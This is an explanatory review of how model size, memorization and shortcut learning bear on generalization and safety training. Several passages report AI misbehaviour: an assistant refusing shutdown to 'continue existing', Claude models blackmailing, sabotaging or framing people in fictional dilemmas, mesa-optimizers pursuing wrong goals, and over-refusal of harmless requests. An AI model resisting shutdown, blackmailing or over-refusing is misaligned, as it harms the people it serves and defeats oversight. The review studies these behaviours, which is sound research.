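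The argument holds only if the learner cannot predict the label from the other examples. That is true of capital cities and many odd photographs, but not of multiplication, where a learner with the right method needs no stored examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that high accuracy requires memorizing such single examples, but cautions that these theoretical settings may not carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

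Forgetting details therefore harms small models even when it lets them learn patterns, because some of those details are a model's only information about a kind of case that will come up again.

### Facts go before the ability to use a prompt

If a model loses its least useful features first, shrinking it should damage its recall of individual facts before it damages skills the model uses all the time. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, which tested models that are now several generations old. They compared the models' ability to recall facts from pretraining, tested with trivia questions, with their ability to use information in the prompt, which requires no change to their parameters.

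They shrank models from the OPT and LLaMA families, with 13 to 33 billion parameters, by pruning, which sets the least important parameters to zero. Then they recorded how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

| What the model had to do | Parameters removable |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answer questions with the evidence in the prompt | 50–60% |
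| Answer from made-up evidence that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learn an invented classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The tasks with invented rules are the most informative part of the test because facts about the world don't help with them. Each example in the prompt was a list of four whole numbers with a label, and the model had to label a new list. The researchers also made the task harder, in case the models had succeeded only because it was easy, and pruned models still did well.

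As size decreased across separately trained models, recall also declined before the ability to use evidence in the prompt. On questions answered from memory, the OPT model with 13 billion parameters was more than 5% less accurate than the one with 30 billion. When the prompt contained the evidence, even the model with 6.7 billion stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while learning from a prompt may need only one general mechanism for every task. How often each ability is useful may also matter. A model can use information from earlier in the text on almost every page it reads, whereas any single fact rarely comes up. Jin and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

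One of their results supports Karpathy's suspicion that memories get in the way. After pruning, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model became 9.7% more accurate at answering from made-up evidence that contradicted what it had learned, presumably because it had lost some of the facts that conflicted with the prompt. This was the largest of a few such gains. The result also supports Mowshowitz's point, because the pruned model followed its instructions better but recalled less.

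Learning from a prompt is only one kind of generalization. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) tested how well BART, an older model with at most about 400 million parameters, could reason about a passage. They trained one version on a collection of question-answering datasets and another on the same collection plus simple numerical reasoning exercises, such as finding who had the lowest total in a match report. To rule out memorization, they scored both versions on questions that did not closely resemble anything in the training data.

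The exercises raised the score on 652 such questions from DROP, a test of numerical reading, from 41.7 to 45.5. On 197 questions from ROPES, which asks about causes and effects in a described situation, the score rose from 41.9 to 52.6. Scores on five other tests did not change significantly. A small model can therefore learn a skill that carries over to new questions, at least when its trainers supply many examples of that skill. Hartill and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which BART did badly on factual questions unless its training data contained a match. They did not compare models of different sizes, so their experiment doesn't show that being small helped.

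The 2026 model VibeThinker-3B shows the same split. It was strong at competition mathematics but weaker on science questions that depend on knowledge. Its trainers concentrated on mathematics and programming, so those tasks were common in its training even though they are rare in ordinary text.

### Which training passages shape an answer

Another way to study generalization is to find which training passages most affect a model's answer. If the model answers by matching words, those passages should share words with the question. If it has learned something more general, they should share a subject or an idea. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to compare models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

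Retraining a large model once for every passage would be far too expensive, so they estimated what one extra copy of a passage would do. The estimate is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's prediction error on passage z. The two gradients, marked ∇, are the directions in parameter space that raise f and L fastest. Training on the passage moves the parameters against the gradient of L, so the passage's influence is high if this also makes the answer more likely. The middle term corrects for how sensitive the model's existing predictions are to each parameter change, and includes a small constant λ to keep the calculation stable.

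In one test, the prompt asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, saying it wanted to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that grew used to "existing" under their own authority. For the largest model, the top passages had few words in common with the exchange but similar themes. They included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man near death in a desert.

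Larger models also transferred more of what they learned between languages. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange, the English passages that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translation in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size. Famous quotations, for which memorization is the right strategy, were an exception to the general trend. In models of every size, the most influential passages contained the quotation itself.

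This contradicts the simple version of the storage argument, that a model with less room should rely more on ideas and less on particular strings of words. It fits Goedecke's example of the small model that had a pattern for "dog" but none for "animal". The concept of wanting to survive connects passages that look nothing alike, and each connection is rare in the training text, so on the utility account a small model would tend not to learn that concept.

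The method has serious limits. It estimates the effect of small changes around a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as grokking. They searched only part of the training data, and the most striking examples come from a few chosen prompts. They also found a surprising weakness in the large models. Although these models can connect a desert story with a computer's shutdown, a passage has almost no influence on them when it mentions two linked phrases in the opposite order from the prompt.

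*Under the Influence* (2026) tests the method on small models built like GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. It reports a related trend for reflexive pronouns such as "herself", where a model has to find the noun the pronoun refers to. As scale increased, the influential passages contained more related grammatical structures. The paper predicts less change for sentences that begin with "there is", because a model can handle them with a simple word pattern.

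### Common, simple rules and rare, complex ones

The two studies at the start of this section put networks under different kinds of pressure. Barron and White trained networks only on sums, which a network could either memorize or solve by learning a pattern. Limited capacity made memorizing slow, and the smallest network learned a pattern simple enough to fit. In the OLMo experiments, the rule competed for limited capacity with the whole of English, and training on ordinary text erased the rule.

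A small model can therefore learn a rule because it is small, but the best examples involve simple tasks that dominate the training data. Even then the effect is fragile. When Barron and White added the capitals, the smallest network lost both the pattern and most of the answers, even though arithmetic still made up 196 of the 246 training lines. The utility theory does not fully explain this, because it doesn't model a network that could either memorize a task or find its rule. But Huang, Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a larger scale when they mixed sums with random answers.

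Developers can make a task less rare by raising its share of the training data, as the trainers of VibeThinker-3B did with mathematics, instead of paying for a larger model. They have the same choice with safety training if safety examples make up a small part of the data.

Shrinking a model does not provide the clean separation of reasoning from knowledge that Karpathy's cognitive core would require. A small model is likely to remember the capital of France because it comes up so often, but it may never learn a rule that appears once in every ten training batches.

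## When the simplest rule is not the intended one

In the arithmetic experiments, the rule that fitted every training case was also the one the researchers wanted. Real training data often also allow a shortcut, which is a simpler rule that works on most training cases but is not the one the trainers intended. Limited capacity and training that favours short descriptions both push a model towards short rules, so either can lead it to learn the shortcut.

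### The cost of fifty exceptions

Suppose a company trains a model to pick out complaints from 1,000 customer messages. The intended rule is that a complaint expresses dissatisfaction. A much cruder rule, that a complaint contains the word "refund", gives the right label for 950 of them. To get all 1,000 right, a model that uses the shortcut must also record which 50 messages are exceptions. A code designed for 5% exceptions spends 4.32 bits on each exception and 0.074 bits on each ordinary message, which comes to

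50 × 4.32 + 950 × 0.074 ≈ 286 bits

If the shortcut itself takes 20 bits, the shortcut and its exceptions take 306. What a model learns then depends on how much room it has and how many bits the intended rule needs:

| Cost of the intended rule | Room for 2,000 bits | Room for 250 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | Intended rule, if training favours short descriptions | Intended rule, or the shortcut with errors |
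| 1,000 bits | Shortcut plus all 50 exceptions | Shortcut with errors |

A size limit can rule out the 306 bits and leave room for the intended rule only if that rule takes fewer bits. But then a large model would also learn the intended rule if its training favours the shortest account. Being small helps only when the large model's training doesn't do this, for example when the model learns the shortcut early and then memorizes the exceptions one at a time.

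When the intended rule takes a lot of capacity, both models use the shortcut, and both mislabel about 5% of new messages, because memorizing exceptions doesn't help the large model label new ones. The small model has one advantage here, which is that its mistakes show up in training, where the developers can see them, while the large model gets a perfect training score.

### More data can make the intended rule cheaper

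The list of exceptions grows with the data, so in the example, an intended rule of 1,000 bits is shorter than the simpler rule plus its exceptions once there are more than about 3,400 messages.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction on images in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the label, but its colour usually matched the label too and was easier to learn. Because description length depends on the language used, the researchers measured each rule's length in bits by how hard it was for the networks to learn. They added up the excess prediction error that a network made before it had learned the rule.

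They used these costs to predict how much data networks would need before switching from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all their set-ups.

More data did not always help. In another set-up, each image also carried a small watermark that predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, but using it meant memorizing many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more. Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the size of the network, so their results support the bit-counting but do not show what a small model would do.

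They also suggest that pretraining makes the intended rule easier to learn, because a pretrained model already has parts of it. A language model trained on millions of angry letters does not have to learn what dissatisfaction is from 1,000 messages. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar hope for safety training, that human feedback is close enough to human values for the intended behaviour to be the simplest fit. As support, it cites experiments in which strong models corrected some of the errors in feedback from weaker ones. If this hope is right, models that learned more in pretraining have an advantage, and those are usually the larger ones.

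### When larger networks did worse on rare groups

The best evidence that small networks can avoid a shortcut comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people in it are women, so a network can use gender as a shortcut, though this fails on blond men. They gave photographs from rare groups extra weight, so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in training.

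They then varied the network's width from 1 to 96, or from under 2,000 parameters to roughly 11 million if the design has its usual layout. The smallest network mislabelled 25.6% of new photographs in its worst group, the one with the highest error rate. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph mislabelled more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average error was lower. A second test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. A classifier with about 90 adjustable parameters had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the lowest worst-group error among classifiers large enough to fit all the training data was 42.4%.

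The large networks labelled every blond man in the training set correctly, but in new photographs they mislabelled blond men more often than any other group. They had memorized the rare examples and used a pattern that worked only for the common ones.

A simulation by Sagawa and colleagues shows why training might lead a model to rely on a shortcut. They generated 3,000 examples, each with noisy evidence about the true label and much cleaner evidence about a second attribute that matched the label 90% of the time. A model that uses the second attribute as a shortcut has to memorize the 300 examples where it doesn't match the label. With the noise they chose, even the best use of the evidence about the true label fails on about 16% of examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorize around 476. If training favours memorizing as few examples as possible, it leads to the shortcut. A small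 model cannot memorize either set, and the extra weight on rare examples increases the loss from the shortcut's errors, so the model does better using the noisy evidence about the true label.

They proved a version of this for a linear classifier whose spare parameters can each help to store an example. For a model that fits all its training data, the overall size of the parameters ‖w‖² satisfies

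- using the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · (number of rare examples) is achievable
- using the intended feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c · (number of all examples)

where a, b and c are constants. Training in this setting ends at the smallest parameters that fit, so the shortcut wins when rare examples are scarce enough. If they make up at most one example in 2,001 and the shortcut is clean, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Under similar conditions, a model with no spare parameters gets less than a quarter wrong.

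Larger models no longer did worse when the researchers changed the data. In the simulation, large models beat all the small ones when the groups were equally common, and they also did better when the shortcut was less informative. On CelebA, the researchers removed photographs from the common groups until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, far lower than that of the small network trained on all the data.

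Small networks also lost their advantage when training gave the rare groups no extra weight. Worst-group error then stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on the bird dataset at every network size. Limited capacity alone did not remove the shortcut. Someone had to identify the rare groups and give them extra weight, which safety trainers cannot do for kinds of request they have not thought of.

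In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at training that gives no examples extra weight. Across several image networks and the language model BERT, larger models never did worse than smaller ones on the worst group, and larger pretrained models often did better. On the bird photographs, a pretrained network of about 60 million parameters had roughly 18% less worst-group error than one of about 11 million. Pretrained BERT models also improved with size on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, which fits the idea that pretraining makes the intended rule easier to learn.

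### What pruned networks lose

If a lack of room pushed networks from shortcuts to intended rules, pruned networks should do better on the cases where the shortcut fails.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, ran a similar test on CelebA, without giving rare groups extra weight. Their full network, with about 11 million parameters, missed 62.65% of blond men, who made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. After the researchers removed 95% of its parameters, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. The share of blond men it missed rose to about 68%, so the smaller network still relied on the shortcut.

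Hooker and colleagues instead emphasize that the rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by 49.54%, against 6.32% for women. They conclude that compression preserves average performance by sacrificing performance on rare features. The increase for men was small in absolute terms, from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The share of blond women the network missed also rose, from 19% to about 27%, so not every loss fell on the rarest group.

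A broader study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Removing half the parameters lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% removed, the number of such classes rose to 637. People who examined the affected images judged that 44% required fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Each figure was 9% for other images. Pruning therefore removed some memorized errors, which does no harm. But the pruned networks also coped less well with blurred, noisy and otherwise unusual images, which is the opposite of what the optimistic claim predicts.

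*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on text, using BERT and an older type of language network. The losses again fell on a minority of examples, which tended to be longer and harder to read. For example, a pruned model classified "There is a woman painting" as contradicting a sentence about a woman painting a mural. Unlike in the image studies, the losses were not concentrated in rare classes, but they included many of the training examples that most influence how well the model generalizes. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found a subtler loss in small language models. After heavy quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, the models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

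A pruned network differs from one that was small from the start. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that compression does more damage to larger language models, so some of these losses may come from the pruning and not from the final size.

### Shortcuts in small language models

Always writing "a" rather than "an" is a good shortcut for a language model, because "a" is far more common. The intended rule requires the model to anticipate the next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen-3 models that differ only in size on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

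The smaller models had part of the mechanism for the intended rule, but it was too weak to override the default. In a related test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". When the researchers amplified the internal features that represented the coming word, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose "an" much more often.

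Other language tests gave similar results. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that the predictions of smaller models stay closer to the statistics of single words and very short sequences, and suggests that limited capacity may be the reason. *CxMP* (2026) tested whether models understand who gave what to whom in sentences such as "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt." Mid-sized models showed signs of crude strategies, such as always choosing the first name or the nearest one, and larger models showed fewer. During training, a model first answered at random, then picked up the crude strategies and later became more accurate.

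Shortcuts in fine-tuning data are closer to the problem that safety trainers face. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put a shortcut into 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning examples for mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. The models often, but not always, did worse with the higher share, so even a common shortcut does not determine what a model learns. None of the three fine-tuning methods they tried was best in every case.

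### Compact programs that search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) apply the compression argument to goals. They ask when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, their term for a model that itself searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internal objective.

Their example is a long maze. If a route has 2,000 junctions with two exits each, listing the turns takes 2,000 bits. A program that explores the maze and backs out of dead ends might take half as many, and it would solve other mazes too. Training that favours short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if it only ever used one maze. The worry about safety depends on several premises:

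1. The task needs behaviour that would take a lot of room to store as a list of responses.
2. Training favours compact programs, or the model has no room for longer ones.
3. A search procedure is shorter than the behaviour it produces.
4. Training can reach that procedure through a series of small improvements.
5. The training data also fit an objective that is simpler than the intended one.

The last premise is the shortcut problem again. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red, and the model earns a reward for reaching a door. A model that searches for doors and one that searches for red things behave identically in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the model that searches for red things would competently go to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues expect that several wrong objectives will usually be simpler than the right one, because a wrong objective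 only has to match the right one on the training data, and many do.

The fourth premise is the weakest for small models. A search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so training may never produce one. A larger model can represent more kinds of program, so search is more likely to be among them. Search also takes many steps of computation, and small language models usually have fewer layers to carry them out. Having fewer layers matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, as VibeThinker-3B does, because it can store intermediate results in its text.

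Hubinger and colleagues write that a large capacity may be "both a blessing and a curse". It makes a model more likely to learn to search, but it also leaves room to represent the intended objective accurately. A small model that did learn to search might be able to represent only a rough version of that objective.

The 2019 argument is deliberately theoretical, with no experiments. There is good evidence that models can learn the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to its old location. But a fixed habit of heading for one spot could produce the same behavior, so the result does not show that the agent was searching.

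Evidence of internal planning in language models is recent and limited. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Larger models were better at this when choosing between "a" and "an". When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned the rest of the line around it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about upcoming text was easier to detect in larger models from three families, but whether a model used it depended on its size and design. The argument about mesa-optimizers requires a model to compare several plans against an objective, which is much more than preparing for one later word.

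## What safety training stores in a model

Limited capacity can push a model towards compact rules, good or crude, only if the training data take up a noticeable share of that capacity. The earlier estimate for safety training counted only the decision to comply or refuse, at one bit per request. But trainers also teach a model what to write when it refuses, and the wording takes far more capacity to store than the decision.

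### How much room the replies need

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 10,000 replies to harmful requests, each 100 tokens long. A pretrained model can already predict much of a sensible reply, so memorizing one means storing only the part it could not predict. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured prediction errors that give a rough figure for this part. For Llama-3-8B, replies written to fit the request took about 1.8 bits per token. Rounding up to 2 bits gives an estimate for the whole dataset:

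10,000 replies × 100 tokens × 2 bits = 2 million bits

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model can hold 3.6 billion bits, so memorizing every reply word for word would take less than 0.1% of its capacity. At the lower rate of 0.78 bits per parameter, the share is about 0.26%. A smaller model predicts text less well than Llama-3-8B and would have more to store, but even twice as many bits would take only about 0.5% of its capacity at the lower rate.

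Some safety datasets are much larger. Anthropic used up to 85 million tokens in an experiment described below. At 2 bits per token, that is 170 million bits, or 5% to 22% of the capacity of a billion-parameter model. The data would not fill the model, but at 22%, the formula from the division experiments implies that memorizing it would take about eleven times as long. The optimistic argument could begin to apply to very small models trained on datasets of that size.

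These figures are calculated as if the model were empty, but pretraining may have left little unused capacity. The safety data alone cannot fill even a small model, so any pressure to generalize arises because that data competes for capacity with what the model has already stored.

Changing the behaviour may not require updating many parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a preprint in which updating about 1% of a model's parameters more than halved the success rate of attacks while preserving the model's performance. In a billion-parameter model, 1% is 10 million parameters, which could hold the 2 million bits several times over. The result shows that a few parameters can have a large influence, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* warns against concluding that a behaviour occupies a fixed number of parameters.

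### Refusals learned as fixed strings

Safety-trained models often refuse requests in the same few words. Binchi Zhang's team gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, and half of its replies began "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among its replies to 1,000 harmless requests appeared in about 1% of them.

A stock refusal takes very little space to store. If it is ten unpredictable tokens long, it takes roughly 100 bits, and the model needs to store it only once for all harmful requests. If 1,000 of 10,000 training requests are harmful, a list of which ones to refuse adds at most about 4,700 bits. Separate replies to those 1,000 requests would take about 200,000 bits by the estimate above. Limited capacity would therefore favour the stock refusal, in line with the pessimistic prediction, but so would training that favours short descriptions.

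To see how models learn such strings, Binchi Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of harmless and harmful instructions. They paired the harmful ones with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a reply written for that request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Within roughly 100 steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests outside its training data. It had generalized in the sense that it did not rely on a list of requests. But it had learned to produce an arbitrary string, and the meaning of the refusal seems to have played little part.

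The researchers also measured how strongly each kind of reply pushes on the parameters at the start of training. This is the size of the gradient, and they computed it for the last layer of Llama-3-8B on the same four harmful requests:

| Reply in the training data | Bits per token before training | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 9.7 | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 10.2 | 54.4 |
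| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Reply written for the request | 1.8 | 7.3 |

The fixed refusal pushes about as hard as the arbitrary sentence and eight times as hard as a reply tied to the request. Adding an explanation to the refusal reduces the push, but much less than tying the reply to the request does. The sample was only four requests, and the replies differed in length as well as content. Binchi Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement does not separate the effects of length, relevance and familiar wording.

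They then tested whether the behaviour lasts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. Some versions learned stock refusals drawn at random from a list, and others learned replies that explained what was wrong with the request. Next, they trained all the versions on another 10,000 harmless instructions. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the version with stock refusals gave harmful responses 49.3% of the time before the extra training and 74.8% after it. The version with explanatory replies went from 28.8% to 58.7%.

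The explanatory replies did better than the stock refusals both before and after further training, but in this model the rate of harmful responses rose slightly more with them, by 30 percentage points against 26. Llama-3-8B fits the researchers' account more closely, with a rise of about 26 points for explanatory replies and about 38 for stock refusals. There is good evidence that further training easily overwrites stock refusals, but weaker evidence that explanatory replies withstand it, because both models still ended up giving harmful responses more than half the time. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it can't show whether smaller ones rely more on fixed strings.

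Explaining a refusal did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, over-refusal (declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) was 9.6% with explanations and 9.2% with stock refusals. But a longer reply can include more harmful detail. Under a strict standard for detailed harmful content, 5.2% of replies from the model with explanations failed, compared with 4.0% from the model with stock refusals. Under a looser standard, the model with explanations failed less often, at 20.8% compared with 23.5%.

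### What ten examples can teach

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, got most of the effect of safety training with ten examples. This suggests that safety training doesn't have to store a definition of harm, which would take many examples to learn. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on three safety datasets, first with about 1,000 examples from each and then with only ten. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, much like the dog owner's question about rat poison.

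| Training data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten examples contain far too little information to explain what makes a request harmful. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had this knowledge and that the training activated it. But the trained models refused crudely, relying heavily on templates such as "I should not answer this question" and declining about half or more of the harmless requests.

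The R1-ACT results suggest why. The ten training examples were all harmful requests, so the model could fit them by refusing everything. The full dataset includes some harmless requests, and the model first judges whether each request is harmful. After that training, it answered 81.2% of the harmless requests. The model had the same number of parameters in both cases, so limited capacity did not cause it to learn the cruder rule. More examples are not enough by themselves, since training on a hundred times as many from DirectRefusal left over-refusal almost unchanged.

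If safety training mainly activates what a model learned in pretraining, a small model is limited by the concepts it has rather than by lack of storage. In the study of influential training passages, the smallest model connected texts by shared strings of words, while the largest connected them by theme. A small model might therefore tie its refusals to words like "poison" because it has no better concept to use. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues tested no model smaller than 7 billion parameters.

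Anthropic encountered crude refusals in 2022 while developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains to earn high scores from that model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that many early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

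Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected their data. They had asked people to provoke the model and then pick the *more* harmful of two replies. From these comparisons, the assistant learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough to score very well. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

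### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety training can teach something broader. The work mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose parameter counts Anthropic has not published. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

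The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts (about 30 million tokens) in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, using prompts that led the model to discuss its values and reasons. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

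A quite different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude takes no action and is under no threat, so the examples look much less like the test. Yet the model trained on them also did best overall on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, misbehaved far less often in unfamiliar situations.

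Training on the advice generalized better than training on the larger set of dilemmas, even though, at 2 bits per token, the advice comes to about 6 million bits and the dilemmas to 170 million. This is the opposite of what we would expect if filling a model's capacity were what made it learn principles. The content of the examples mattered more than how much of the model's capacity they might fill.

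Training on advice helped little unless Claude first rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. More varied exercises also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises.

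Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how these methods work across model sizes. If small models make fewer connections between situations that look different, being given reasons may help them less than it helped Claude. Anthropic had still not solved the problem seven months later, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

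### The cost in other abilities

If safety behaviour competes with what a model already holds, small models should lose more of their other abilities when they learn it. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

where both scores come from the same tests of general ability.

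In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that smaller models scored much lower on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues note that the comparison may be biased because they collected the feedback with 52-billion-parameter models. The training replies therefore resembled what the largest model would have written anyway, but may have been unlike what the small models would have written.

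Their preference models, which each had to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, show competition between two goals more directly. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one of 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so improving one judgement does less damage to the other. They also expect larger models to have a lower alignment tax because they forget less when they learn something new. This fits the OLMo experiments, in which training on ordinary text disturbed a rare skill more in the smaller model.

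Some of the drop in small models' performance after safety training may have nothing to do with storage. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found a similar pattern without any safety training, using only a prompt before each problem that showed the model how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves. Among models fine-tuned on computer code, the smaller ones did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. A prompt changes no parameters, so it cannot have overwritten anything, and it may just have confused the small models.

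These are old models, and the gap between small and large has since moved. The more recent experiments by Xie and colleagues show that a model of 7 billion parameters can still pay a heavy tax, and that one of 32 billion is not exempt. They trained both on DirectRefusal, then on a version of it that each model had first restated in its own words. The averages below cover the three tests that both models took, two in mathematics and one in graduate-level science:

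| Parameters | Before safety training | After the original examples | After the restated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 67.4% | 20.9% | 58.2% |
| 32 billion | 82.3% | 56.0% | 73.4% |

The smaller model lost 47 percentage points and the larger one 26 with the original examples, but both lost about 9 with the restated ones. The difference almost disappeared although neither model's capacity had changed. This suggests that the smaller model's extra loss came mostly from unfamiliar training text, not from the capacity that the safety behaviour needed. The result covers only one pair of models and one dataset, and restating the examples made both models about three percentage points less safe.

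Displacement is unlikely to explain such a large loss, because a thousand short refusals contain perhaps 200,000 bits and the smaller model can hold more than 5 billion bits, even at 0.78 bits per parameter. The damage is more likely a side effect of how training changed the parameters. For instance, DirectRefusal pairs its refusals with very short reasoning, and a model that learned to reason that briefly would do badly on hard mathematics even if it had not forgotten any.

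Another test supports this reading. The researchers froze the original parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model at reduced precision and trained a small set of added parameters on the restated examples. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, while average accuracy on four reasoning tests went from 57.8% to 59.2%. The same method had no effect on safety with the original examples, so the comparison isn't clean. But the test does show that a model of this size can learn to refuse without losing its ability to reason.

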